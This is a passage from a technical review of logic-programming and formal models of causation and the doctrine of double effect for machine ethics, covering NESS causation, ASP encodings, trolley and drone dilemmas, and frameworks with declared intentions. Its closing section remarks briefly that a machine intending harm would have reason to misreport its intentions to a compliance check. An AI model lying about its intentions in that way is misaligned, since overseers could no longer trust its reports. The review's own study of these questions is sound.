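That program has no "or" in its preconditions, so a programmer would have to write a separate discharge for each factory. In the preemption version, the medicine discharge occurs at time 2. Its effect `lake_polluted` holds at time 3, so under the rule the discharge counts as having polluted the lake, even though the lake was already polluted. The plant fault occurs again at time 3 because nothing has ended the pollution. The chain now leads from making medicine to the fault, so both factories count as causes. The 2018 paper has no such example, but the result follows from its printed rules.

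If the programmer lets the fault occur only once, the 2018 rule gives the right answer, because it requires each link in a chain to start later than the one before. But the error returns if the water plant is closed until time 4, because both discharges then come before the fault. The 2015 rule has no times on its links and classifies the medicine factory as a cause in every variant.

When Berreby and colleagues define the effects of omissions, they assume that well-defined actions "do not make true what is already true". This assumption would avoid the problem if a programmer extended it to the discharges by making a clean lake a precondition of each one. The medicine waste would then never enter the lake, although in the story it raises the pollution to twice the threshold. Sarmiento and colleagues prefer to keep such events in the record without attributing an effect to them. Their example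 is pressing a light switch when the light is already on.

### The NESS test and its rivals

The usual legal test for causation, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have occurred without the act. In both versions of the pollution story, the village would still have lost its water without the speaker factory, and also without the medicine factory. By this test, neither factory caused the harm.

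Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", to deal with this failure. Under it, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual, earlier conditions that together were enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. A condition can therefore be a cause even if the outcome could have happened without it.

In the duplication version, speaker waste forms one sufficient set, and medicine waste with a broken treatment unit forms another. Both sets are complete when the lake becomes polluted, so both factories are causes. In the preemption version, only the set with the speaker waste is complete at that moment.

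The dominant definition of actual causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, also handles such cases, but Sarmiento and colleagues reject its method. Bourgne illustrates the issue with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In one of the example's equations, Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's rock does not hit.

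To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the definition holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw made the difference. But according to the equations, Billy's rock would have hit if Suzy had not thrown. Halpern conceded in a 2018 talk that this step was "sort of violating the way the world works". Versions of the definition also differ in which facts can be held fixed, and Sarmiento and colleagues regard this as close to a policy choice.

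Bourgne's own encoding needs no impossible situation. A rock can hit only an intact bottle, and a hand-written priority fact puts Suzy's hit before Billy's, so Billy's hit never occurs. But without that fact, both rocks would hit at once, and both throws would be causes by the definition below.

Sarmiento and colleagues want a causal test that makes no judgement about blame. They follow Wright, who divides a legal inquiry into three questions: whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether other causes reduce or remove the person's liability. Only the second question is purely factual. They illustrate the confusion of blame with causation using La Fontaine's fable, in which a wolf accuses a lamb of disturbing his drinking water. When the lamb answers that it is drinking downstream, the wolf accuses it of having insulted him. Even if the lamb had insulted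 him, that would not have disturbed the water.

### From the test to a definition

The formal version of the test works on a simulation in which every fluent is either true or false at each time. It proceeds as follows:

1. *Effects.* Each event has a list of effects, and an effect may have its own condition. For example, pressing a switch may light a lamp only if the power is on.
2. *Actual effects.* When an event occurs, its actual effects are those whose conditions hold and which are not already true. With `[c]l` for an effect `l` that has condition `c`, and `S` for the state at that moment:

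```
actualEff(e,S) = { l : [c]l is in eff(e), c holds in S, l is not in S }
```

3. *Backing.* To explain why some condition is true, the definition looks for a smallest set of true fluents, or negations of fluents, that is enough to make it true. Sarmiento and colleagues call this set the backing. A condition with an "or" in it may have several.
4. *Direct causes.* For each member of the backing, the definition goes back to the last time it became true. The events that had it as an actual effect at that time are direct causes.
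5. *Chains.* If a direct cause is an automatic event, the definition asks what made its own triggering condition true, and repeats the search from there.
6. *Actual causes.* One event is an actual cause of another if this search, starting from the other event's triggering condition, leads back to it.

The definition assigns an artificial event at time −1 to each fluent that is true from the beginning, so the broken treatment unit can appear among the causes even though the story contains no account of how it broke.

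In the preemption version, the search starts from `no_water` at time 3 and finds the plant fault at time 2. The fault's triggering condition is `lake_polluted`, which the discharge at time 1 made true. Only the speaker waste could have triggered that discharge. The medicine waste helps trigger another discharge at time 2, but this one has no actual effect, so the search never reaches the medicine factory.

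Sarmiento and colleagues' electrical example, based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, shows how the definition treats two sufficient causes that arise at different times. A person is strapped into a circuit with three parallel switches and a voltage source. Current flows if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. Switch 1 is closed at the start. At time 0, someone opens it and someone else closes switch 2. At time 1, a third person closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the source.

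The causes of the shock at time 2 are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source. Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving out switch 3 because switch 2 was closed first. They decided that the intuition for leaving it out concerns responsibility, since both switches were closed when the current began to flow. They also say that an earlier definition by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski would count the initial closing of switch 1 as a cause, though it played no part in the shock.

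### Where the search stops

As in the 2018 program, the search continues through automatic events but stops at an action. Sarmiento and colleagues would likewise say that someone who leaves a door open enables a burglary without causing it. They leave a formal definition of enabling to later work but suggest that it could use an action's preconditions instead of its full triggering conditions.

This treatment creates a problem for the terror bombing case. If a programmer writes the enemy's surrender as an automatic event that follows from terror, the killings cause the surrender, and the means rule forbids the raid. But a surrender is a decision, and if the programmer writes it as an action by the enemy government, the search for its causes stops at that action. The killings then cause no good event, and the means rule permits the raid. Neither encoding is in the papers, but both verdicts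 follow from the definition, provided that `causes` in the means rule stands for the new relation.

### Three factories at 60 litres each

Bourgne's talk includes a harder pollution case. Three factories each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic when it contains more than 100 litres. No factory's waste is enough alone, but the river would still be toxic if any one of them had poured none, because the other two would have poured 120 litres. Bourgne asks in his slides what caused the river to become toxic. The slides don't include an answer, but the definition gives one.

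Fluents in this language are true or false and cannot store a number of litres. A programmer can instead use one fluent for each factory's waste and list the pairs that are enough:

```
toxic if (w1 and w2) or (w1 and w3) or (w2 and w3)
```

If all three factories pour at time 0, all three fluents hold at time 1, and there are three backings, one for each pair of fluents. The set of all three fluents is not a backing, because it contains more than is needed. Each factory's fluent belongs to two of the pairs and is necessary to both, because the other factory's 60 litres would not be enough alone. All three factories are therefore causes.

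Which factories are causes depends on when they pour. If they pour at times 0, 1 and 2, only the first two are causes, because their waste triggers the toxicity before the last factory's waste arrives. If one factory pours at time 0 and the other two pour together at time 1, all three are causes again.

Whether a factory counts as a cause can also depend on how the programmer divides the waste. Suppose one factory pours 120 litres into a river and another pours 60. If the programmer records the large discharge as one fluent, it is sufficient alone, and the small factory is not a cause. If the programmer records it as two fluents of 60 litres, the small factory's waste can form a sufficient pair with either half, so the small factory is a cause, even though the river still contains 180 litres of waste.

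A programmer might try to avoid listing pairs by using conditional effects. Each pouring would start the fluent `some_waste`, and would make the river toxic if `some_waste` already held. When the three factories pour simultaneously, `some_waste` does not yet hold, so the river does not become toxic despite receiving 180 litres. When they pour one after another, the river becomes toxic at the second pouring. By the 2022 definition, only the second factory is then a cause, because the search covers what triggered an event but not what satisfied the condition on its effect. Bourgne's 2023 slides add this missing step by including the events that caused other events to have their actual effects, which would make the first factory a cause too. These results, like those for the three factories, are derived here from the definitions.

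### The translation into ASP

As in the 2017 design, the ASP rules that simulate the story and find the causes stay the same for every problem. The main causal rules, with simpler names and without the parallel rule for fluents that end, are:

```
starts(E,F,T) :- applies(E,Eff,T), in(Eff,F), not holds(F,T).

direct(o(E,T), h(F,T+1)) :- starts(E,F,T).
direct(O, h(L,T+1)) :- direct(O,h(L,T)), inertia(h(L,T),h(L,T+1)).
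direct(O, h(C,T))   :- direct(O,h(P,T)), part(h(P,T),h(C,T)).

ness(O,H)  :- direct(O,H).
ness(O1,H) :- actual(O1,O2), ness(O2,H).
actual(O,o(E,T)) :- ness(O,h(C,T)), happens(E,C,T), auto(E,C,Eff).
```

Here `o(E,T)` means that event `E` occurs at time `T`, and `h(C,T)` means that condition `C` is true at that time. The first rule includes the check `not holds(F,T)`, which the older programs lacked. Under the rule with `inertia`, an event remains the cause of a fluent for as long as the fluent lasts.

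Inertia applies only to single fluents and their negations. This restriction prevents a wrong result in a variant of the circuit where the source is on from the start and current flows throughout, first through switch 1 and then through switch 2. If the causes of "current is flowing" also persisted by inertia, switch 1 would still count as a cause after someone had opened it.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that the rules are sound (they derive only relations that fit the definition) and complete (they derive all of them), in three theorems that cover direct causes, causes through chains and actual causes. They prove soundness by induction on the time between cause and effect. They support the program with these proofs and worked examples, not running times.

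The theorems apply to conditions written as a list of alternatives with no redundant members. This restriction matters in practice. In the case of the 120-litre factory, a programmer might list every combination that makes the river toxic:

```
toxic if big or (big and small)
```

The second alternative is redundant because the large discharge is enough without the small one. The definition excludes this alternative, but the printed rules accept any alternative that holds, so the program would report the small factory as a cause.

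The printed translation also has no way to attach a condition to an effect. Its rule for `starts` checks that the effect is on the event's list and not already true, but the definition of actual effects also requires the effect's condition to hold. The proofs as printed therefore cover only events with unconditional effects.

Even within these limits, the theorems guarantee only that the program agrees with the definition. They do not show that the NESS test is the right account of causation or that the programmer has described the lake correctly. They also do not cover moral labels or double-effect rules, which belong to a different layer of ACE, so a program could derive every causal relation correctly and still permit an act that the doctrine forbids.

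### Two deaths and one kidney

The means rule can give different results under different causal tests. Suppose two doctors each poison a different patient so that a third patient can receive a kidney. Neither doctor knows about the other. Either death starts the fluent `kidney_available`, and the transplant occurs at time 4, as soon as that fluent holds and the operating theatre is open. The deaths are bad and the transplant is good.

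The doctors may poison their patients at the same time, or one a step after the other. Either way, both patients are dead well before the transplant. The table compares three causal tests, including Pereira and Saptawijaya's, which removes a harm and checks whether the goal still comes about. All the verdicts are this report's own and concern only the means condition.

| Test | Same time: each doctor | In turn: first doctor | In turn: second doctor |
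|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 causal rule | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| NESS definition | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Removing one death | Permits | Permits | Permits |

The counterfactual test permits each killing because the other death would have supplied a kidney. It forbids the killings only if someone tests both deaths together, as Pereira and Saptawijaya did in their example of two allied countries. The NESS definition removes the need to choose between testing the deaths separately or together when they are simultaneous, because each death is necessary to its own sufficient set.

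When the patients die one after the other, `kidney_available` is already true by the time the second patient dies. The second death therefore has no actual effect on the fluent, does not cause the transplant, and is not a means to it. The 2018 rule, however, treats the second death as making the kidney available and forbids the killing.

If the surgeons use the first kidney, the new causal answer is accurate, but the moral verdict is worse than the older rule's, which relied on a causal mistake. The second doctor had the same plan as the first and killed a patient to carry it out. The doctrine condemns both doctors because both intended a death as a means, even though someone else had already made the second doctor's plan unnecessary.

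A working proportionality condition could still forbid the second killing, because the doctor causes one death and no cure. Under the 2018 rule, the same killing would count as a cause of the cure and could satisfy that condition, so a different condition would have to forbid it.

The NESS verdict agrees with the older one if the programmer writes a separate fluent for each kidney and lets either fluent trigger the transplant. Both fluents then hold at time 4, so both deaths are causes, like the two closed switches in the circuit, and the means rule forbids both killings. The choice between one fluent and two therefore determines whether the second doctor has used a death as a means, even though it looks like a matter of convenience.

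The causal test also affects proportionality in the pollution story. Suppose the lost water counts as −100 and the medicine as +60, and the program adds up the values of all of an action's effects. In the duplication version, the medicine factory's total is −40, so starting it is disproportionate. If the speaker factory starts first, the NESS definition no longer counts the lost water as an effect of starting the medicine factory, so the medicine factory's total rises to +60. Under the 2018 rule, the total would stay at −40 as long as the plant fault repeats.

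### Objections to the NESS test

Critics have argued that logic is the wrong tool for formalising Wright's test, because logical sufficiency is not the same as causal sufficiency. If only a discharge can pollute the lake, pollution logically guarantees that a discharge occurred but does not cause it. Sarmiento and colleagues reply that this objection applies to one way of formalising the test, not to the test itself. They point to Alexander Bochman's version in a calculus of causal rules and Sander Beckers's in structural equations. In their own language, causation has a direction, since events produce effects and never the reverse. The requirement that a backing be as small as possible also keeps irrelevant facts out of the sufficient set.

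Another difficulty is that the test gives only yes or no answers. Suppose one factory pours 100 litres and two others pour one litre each into a river that becomes toxic above 100 litres. The large discharge exceeds that threshold only when combined with a small one, so each factory belongs to a sufficient pair, and all three count equally as causes. Wright's scheme leaves any difference between them to the later inquiry into liability. The ACE rules for double effect have no such later stage and use the causal relations directly.

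The duplication version raises a more serious problem for programs that choose actions. If the speaker factory is going to run, the village will lose its water whatever the medicine factory does. Keeping the medicine factory closed would save nobody's water and leave patients without their medicine, yet with the weights above, the NESS-based total makes starting it impermissible. The but-for test leads to a better decision here, although it is worse at identifying what caused the harm. Bourgne distinguishes between judging a decision afterwards and guiding one in advance, and lists a decision theory of causality among his future extensions.

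The claim that the causal layer is purely factual is the hardest to defend. The result can depend on whether the programmer represents two kidneys as one fluent or two, whether they treat a surrender as an action, and whether they encode 120 litres as one discharge or two, just as it can depend on whether they split the collision into a hit and a death.

Unlike the layer it replaced, the new layer also has no relation for prevention. Sarmiento and colleagues consider prevention indispensable for ethical reasoning and planned to add it, but in 2023 Bourgne still listed it as future work, together with omissions, enabling, and the agent's knowledge and intentions.

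## Frameworks in which goals or intentions are declared

By the time of Bourgne's talk, other researchers had made the agent's intentions an input to their programs. Such a program can distinguish someone who diverts a train to save five people from someone who diverts it to kill an enemy, but it depends on somebody entering the intention truthfully.

### An event calculus with an intention operator

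In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) add belief, obligation and intention to an event calculus, and check the doctrine with a theorem prover instead of an answer set solver. They think ordinary logic programs, including those of the LIP6 group, cannot represent states of mind safely, because such programs treat two names for the same thing as interchangeable. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is. If `knows` is an ordinary predicate, "the owner of the knife" can be replaced with "Moe", so the agent both knows and does not know that Moe is the killer.

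Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, blocks this replacement inside its operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. For example, `I(a,t,p)` means that agent `a` intends at time `t` that `p`. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions up to a chosen time horizon:

- *F1.* The program cannot prove that the agent ought not to perform the action.
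- *F2.* The utility of the action's effects, added up over every moment until the horizon, exceeds a threshold.
- *F3a.* The agent intends at least one good effect.
- *F3b.* The program cannot prove that the agent intends a bad effect.
- *F4.* No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, which no earlier formal treatment had included, is that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave it out of the program because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute. F1 and F3b work like negation as failure, so an action passes them if nobody has entered a prohibition or a bad intention.

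An effect `f` is a means to a later effect `g` if `g` becomes false when every formula that mentions anything named in `f` is deleted from the program. In the push case, the bad effect names the onlooker. Without the formulas about the onlooker, nothing stops the trolley, so the onlooker's death is a means to stopping it. In the switch case, the trolley still turns away without the formulas about the person on the side track, so that person's death is a side effect.

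Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's trolley cases have two people on the main track instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The programmer states that the agent ought to save the two. A rule of the logic turns an obligation into an intention if the agent knows what situation it is in and believes that it has the obligation, so the prover derives that the agent intends the two to live. The researchers would have liked the agent to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell their subjects to save the people on the track.

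| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the program | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | 0.49 s, passes | 0.055 s, fails |

The prover took another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. The two cases differ only in F4, which doesn't use the intention operator. The trolley verdicts therefore depend on the test for a means, as they do in the LIP6 programs.

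The operator matters in another example. Two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions, and each has to hit either a human or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Both hit the dog, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that the program needs the intentions themselves, because utilities do not determine them. For instance, winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most people don't intend to win it because they know they probably can't.

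### What the deletion test catches and misses

The results in this part follow from the printed definitions; the 2017 paper does not report them. The deletion test is much harder to evade than the LIP6 means rule. If a programmer splits the collision into a hit and a later death, both still name the onlooker, so the push still fails F4. The push fails even if the programmer writes that it blocks the track and that the blocked track stops the trolley. The statement that the agent pushed the onlooker also names the onlooker, so the test deletes the push along with the obstacle.

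But the test goes wrong when the same person receives the harm and the benefit. Suppose a drug relieves a patient's pain and makes the patient drowsy. If the programmer writes the benefit as a fluent, `comfortable(patient)`, deleting every formula about the patient removes the comfort too, so the program treats the drowsiness as a means and forbids the drug. If the programmer instead writes that the drug ends `in_pain(patient)`, the deletion removes the pain as well, so the benefit remains and the program permits the drug. Pain relief is one of the doctrine's standard uses, so this is a serious flaw. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and admit that it stops being intuitive when two events share an object, as when a bat breaks a window.

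F2 also has to be read generously. The formula subtracts the utility of the fluents that an action ends, but the two people on the main track never die, so throwing the switch ends no death. The action can pass only if the program counts the deaths that it prevents.

On that reading, the result depends on the time horizon. With the push, the onlooker is dead from time 3. Without it, one of the other two would be dead from time 4 and the other from time 5. With a horizon of 5, the push adds three moments of death and prevents three, so its total is 0 and it fails. With a horizon of 6, it adds four and prevents five, so it passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon gives a stronger version of the doctrine, but here it makes the condition easier to meet.

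They also say that their formalisation covers Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which they describe as permitting harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. A program without F4 would follow this description. But F4 is the only condition the push fails, so that program would permit the push, which Kamm's doctrine forbids.

Unlike the LIP6 solver, the prover is limited by the undecidability of first-order logic, which means that no procedure can determine for every formula whether a proof exists. F1 and F3b require establishing that no proof exists. The limitation caused no trouble in programs of about 40 formulas. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) later sketched an algorithm to help automate proofs in the calculus. By then, researchers had also used the calculus to model virtue ethics and weakness of will.

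### Intentions in a causal model

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library for robots in which the programmer lists what the agent intends by each action. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a dilemma by its actions, their consequences, the equations that link them, and a utility for each. Their model of the switch case, with five people on the main track, is short:

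```
c1 := a1                 % throwing the switch kills the one
c2 := not a1             % not throwing it kills the five
u(c1) = -1    u(not c1) = 1
u(c2) = -5    u(not c2) = 5
I(a1) = {a1, not c2}     % intended: the throw, and that the five live
```

The first equation makes the death a direct effect of the action, a shortcut that Sarmiento and colleagues criticise. The shortcut does not affect the doctrine's first condition here, because HERA assigns the action its own utility and checks the nature of the act without using the consequences.

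HERA recognises a means with a but-for test. One consequence causes another if both hold, and the second would fail if the program forced the first to be false. The printed rules have five conditions, which make it possible to run the malicious switch, in which the agent cares only about killing the person on the side track. For this agent, the programmer changes one line:

```
I(a1) = {a1, c1}         % intended: the throw, and that the one dies
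```

The paper has no malicious agent. The verdicts in the last column come from applying its definitions by hand.

| Condition | Rescuer | Murderer |
|---|---|---|
| The act is not bad in itself | Passes | Passes |
| The agent intends no bad consequence | Passes | Fails: the death is intended |
| The agent intends some good consequence | Passes | Fails: there is none |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | Passes | Passes |
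| The consequences have a positive total | Passes: −1 + 5 = 4 | Passes: −1 + 5 = 4 |

The declared intention alone changes the verdict from permissible to forbidden. An agent who wants both the rescue of the five and the death of an enemy would fail only the second condition. The LIP6 rules permit all three agents to throw the switch.

Lindner and colleagues tested three dilemmas. Double effect permits throwing the switch. It also permits a crew to throw the heaviest of four people off a sinking boat to save the other three. In the third dilemma, a care robot tells an elderly man, Mr Smith, that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief that motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. The robot's declared intention includes only the lie and his health, but the false belief is a bad consequence that causes a good one, so the doctrine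 forbids the lie. HERA gives no double-effect verdict on doing nothing, which has no direct consequences in these models.

The boat verdict shows how much depends on the equations. The boat stays afloat because the person has left it, not because the person dies. If the program forces the death to be false, the other three still survive, so the death is not a means. The same reasoning would excuse the push. A programmer who used the switch equations for the push, with `a1` as the push and `c1` as the onlooker's death, would find that HERA permits it. To make HERA forbid it, the programmer has to change one equation:

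```
c2 := not c1             % the five die unless the onlooker dies
```

Both versions give the same deaths for each action and declare the same intention for the agent. But in the second, forcing `c1` to be false kills the five, so the onlooker's death becomes a means. This comparison, which is not in the paper, shows that the programmer may still have to decide whether a harm is a means even when a program declares intentions. In HERA, that decision takes a single line.

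*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a Kantian principle to HERA, but the user still has to write a causal model before the software can check anything. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticises this dependence on a human modeller because the agent cannot revise its causal graph when it encounters new information or a new environment.

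*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA with a stricter condition on means. HERA forbids a bad consequence from causing a good one, while Juno's formula, as printed, requires anything that a bad consequence causes to be bad. If a death in the switch case caused a funeral with a utility of zero, HERA would still permit the switch, but this formula would forbid it.

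### The ONERA model

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, at the French aerospace research centre ONERA, built a model that needs even more hand-written judgements but does not represent intention. They wanted a robot to be able to explain its decisions to a human operator. *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016) presents the model, and *Embedded ethics* (2018) revises it and adds a dilemma about a military drone.

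A state of the world is a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead". A decision leads to an event, and the event changes some of the facts. Doing nothing is also a decision, so the model can judge it. For the push case, the programmer enters the following:

| What the programmer declares | Entry for the push case |
|---|---|
| Decisions and their events | Push: the trolley hits the man. Do nothing: it hits the five. |
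| Values of the resulting facts | Survival is positive and death is negative. |
| Nature of each decision | Pushing is bad. Doing nothing is neutral. |
| Causal links between facts | The man's death leads to the five being alive. |
| Proportionality | The man's death is proportionate to saving the five. Five deaths are not proportionate to saving him. |

The model then applies three rules. The decision must be good or neutral, no negative fact may lead to a positive one, and the negative facts must be proportionate to the positive ones. The verdicts for both trolley cases are:

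| Decision | Nature | Means | Proportionality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Acceptable |
| Do nothing at the switch | Passes | Passes | Fails | Unacceptable |
| Push the man | Fails | Fails | Passes | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing on the bridge | Passes | Passes | Fails | Unacceptable |

In the footbridge case, the agent has no acceptable decision under the model. Defenders of the doctrine would normally allow the agent not to push the man, but the model treats the five deaths as if the agent had caused them and weighs them against the man's survival.

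The test for a means uses a symbol from temporal logic. A negative fact is a means if its occurrence leads to a positive fact in every possible future. Neither paper gives a rule for deriving such links, so the programmer has to supply them. A link from the man's death to the rescue is close to the `i_kill` label of the 2007 program. The formula in the first paper links the man's *death* to the rescue, but Bonnemains and colleagues explain the link by saying that the five are alive because the man "is pushed". If the programmer left out the link, the push would pass the means rule and fail only because the programmer had called it bad.

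The doctrine also forbids harm as an end, but the model does not check for this. Bonnemains and colleagues say that their formalism does not involve intention yet, and they assume that the agent never wishes for negative facts because nobody designed it to be evil. The model would therefore judge a murderer and a rescuer at the switch equally "acceptable". The assumption may be reasonable for a robot judging its own options, but it rules out using the model to judge people or machines whose motives are in doubt.

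### The drone dilemma

In the 2018 dilemma, a drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone can act, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone, or it can carry on and destroy the launcher. The model represents the drone's goal as a fact, "goal reached", which is positive when true, but no rule treats it as an intention.

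| | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Positive facts | Humans safe | Drone undamaged, goal reached, factory safe |
| Negative facts | Drone destroyed, goal not reached, factory threatened | Humans harmed |
| Nature of the decision | Good | Good |
| Means rule | Fails: the drone's destruction saves the humans | Passes |
| Proportionality | Passes | Depends on the criterion |
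| Verdict | Unacceptable | Acceptable or unacceptable |

The model thus forbids the drone to sacrifice itself for civilians and may permit it to let them be harmed. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this and ask whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. They suggest consulting several ethical theories at once. Under their utilitarian rules, blocking the missile is preferable if the programmer ranks human lives above goods. Otherwise, the rules give no verdict.

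The programmer could reverse the double-effect verdict with a smaller change, by listing the drone's destruction as neutral. No remaining negative fact would then lead to the humans' safety, so blocking the missile would pass all three rules. The papers do not test this change, but the result follows from the published facts. Treating the loss of a machine as morally neutral seems at least as natural as treating it as a harm that the doctrine forbids as a means.

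The second verdict depends on how the programmer compares sets of facts. Under one criterion, every negative fact must be proportionate to at least one positive fact. The programmer has declared that harm to the humans is proportionate to saving the factory, so destroying the launcher passes. Under the other criterion, every positive fact must have at least one negative fact proportionate to it. Keeping a drone undamaged is a positive fact, and harm to humans is not proportionate to it, so destroying the launcher fails.

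Both criteria have odd results, which again follow from the definitions and are not in the papers. Under the second, destroying the launcher is unacceptable because it has additional benefits, but would pass if its only benefit were the factory's safety. The second would also accept an action that killed a hundred people, scratched a car and saved one life, provided that the scratch is proportionate to the life. The first would correctly reject that action, but it lets a single benefit outweigh any number of harms, as long as each harm is individually proportionate to it.

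Bonnemains and colleagues criticised the 2015 LIP6 program for basing proportionality only on the number of lives saved. Their own proportionality relation can also compare people with drones and factories, but only because the programmer enters each comparison. In 2018 they acknowledged this and listed many subjective choices, from selecting facts to ranking values. They argued that a formal model at least shows where those choices are.

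### Desires without double effect

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, use answer set programming, like the LIP6 group, but write an agent's desires as explicit facts and rules. Their example is Robin Hood, who desires to steal from anyone rich. With simpler names, the rule is:

```
desires(robin_hood, steal_from(X)) :- agent(X), rich(X).
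```

Agents can also desire states, as Prince John desires to be rich, and another rule makes an action desirable if it would produce a desired state. The program then works out which actions are possible and which are moral, and applies ethical principles in the agent's order of preference. Robin Hood gives to Paul, the only poor person, although he has no desire to, because giving is moral and he ranks moral acts he doesn't desire above desired acts with no moral value.

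The program does not encode double effect. The doctrine appears in the paper only as one of three principles in a table about the murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. In the table, telling the truth and refusing to answer satisfy the doctrine, and lying violates it. Cointe and colleagues give no rules that produce these entries, and do not explain why telling the truth satisfies the doctrine even though it may get someone killed. In *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) explain the six principles that the program does encode, which combine possibility, desire and morality in different ways. None of these principles tests whether a harm is a means to a benefit or proportionate to it.

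Adding the doctrine of double effect would require a causal trace from one consequence to another, as well as a new principle. The printed facts about actions list immediate consequences, such as that giving makes the recipient rich, but the program has no such trace. It could use desires to distinguish a rescuer from a murderer at the trolley switch, but it could not distinguish pulling the switch from pushing someone in front of the trolley.

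The most useful part of the model for double effect is its treatment of other agents. Robin Hood sees Little John give money to Peter. He judges the gift by his own beliefs, under which Peter is not poor, and calls Little John unethical. When the programmer replaces Robin Hood's beliefs with Little John's, under which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, the verdict on the same gift changes to ethical. Cointe and colleagues leave open how one agent would learn another's beliefs and desires.

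### Where a true declaration would come from

A programmer who writes a trolley story can decide what its characters intend, but a real machine's intentions have to be discovered. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to at least the machine's intentions and prohibitions to check whether it complies with the doctrine of double effect. They consider the check impossible if the machine is a black box that only turns inputs into actions. The machine could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on those reports being true, and a machine that intended harm would have a reason to lie.

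The easiest case is a classical planner, a program that takes a goal as input and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a new test for means in such plans, under which one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action that comes before the one that adds the other effect. No effect can therefore be a means in a plan with only one action. If the whole plan is to push the onlooker, the test does not count harm to the onlooker as a means, though Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not mention this result.

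The goal is also explicit in agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions, which store their intentions as data. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it straightforward to determine whether such an agent acted with a given intention. For agents that act under uncertainty and store no such record, it proposes assessing intention with two measures, agency and an "intention quotient". These measures give an estimate, so a double-effect program that used them would also need a rule for how strong the evidence of a bad intention must be.

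Agents trained by reinforcement learning are harder to classify. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal definition by R. A. Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent rewarded for the outcome could count as wanting it. It is less clear that a model-free agent has the belief, because it learns which actions are rewarded without building a model of what they lead to. Such an agent might push the onlooker because pushing has been rewarded, without representing the collision. Even a complete record of its internal states might then contain no intention to declare.

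Stating the doctrine of double effect for a machine is easier than specifying what the machine intends. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", with a plain-language article on double effect. The article forbids intending harm as a means or an end and potentially permits harm that the agent only foresees. Whoever applies it still has to decide which harms the agent intends.

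One proposal is to infer an agent's intentions from its choices. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason for its choice. The test is to suppose that the outcome would happen anyway, and ask whether the agent would then have been just as content with an alternative.

Neither source applies the test to the trolley cases, but it gives the right answers in the switch case. If the walker were going to die anyway, the murderer would have no reason to throw the switch, so he intends the death. The rescuer would still throw it to save the five, so he does not intend the death. The test works without declared intentions if we can find out what each agent would have done.

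In the bridge case, the test's result depends on which outcome the tester names. If the onlooker were certain to die of a heart attack, the agent would still have to push to stop the train, so the agent does not intend the death. If the onlooker were certain to collide with the train anyway, the push would be unnecessary, so the agent intends the collision. The test can replace the declared intention, but someone still has to decide whether the harm is the death or the collision.
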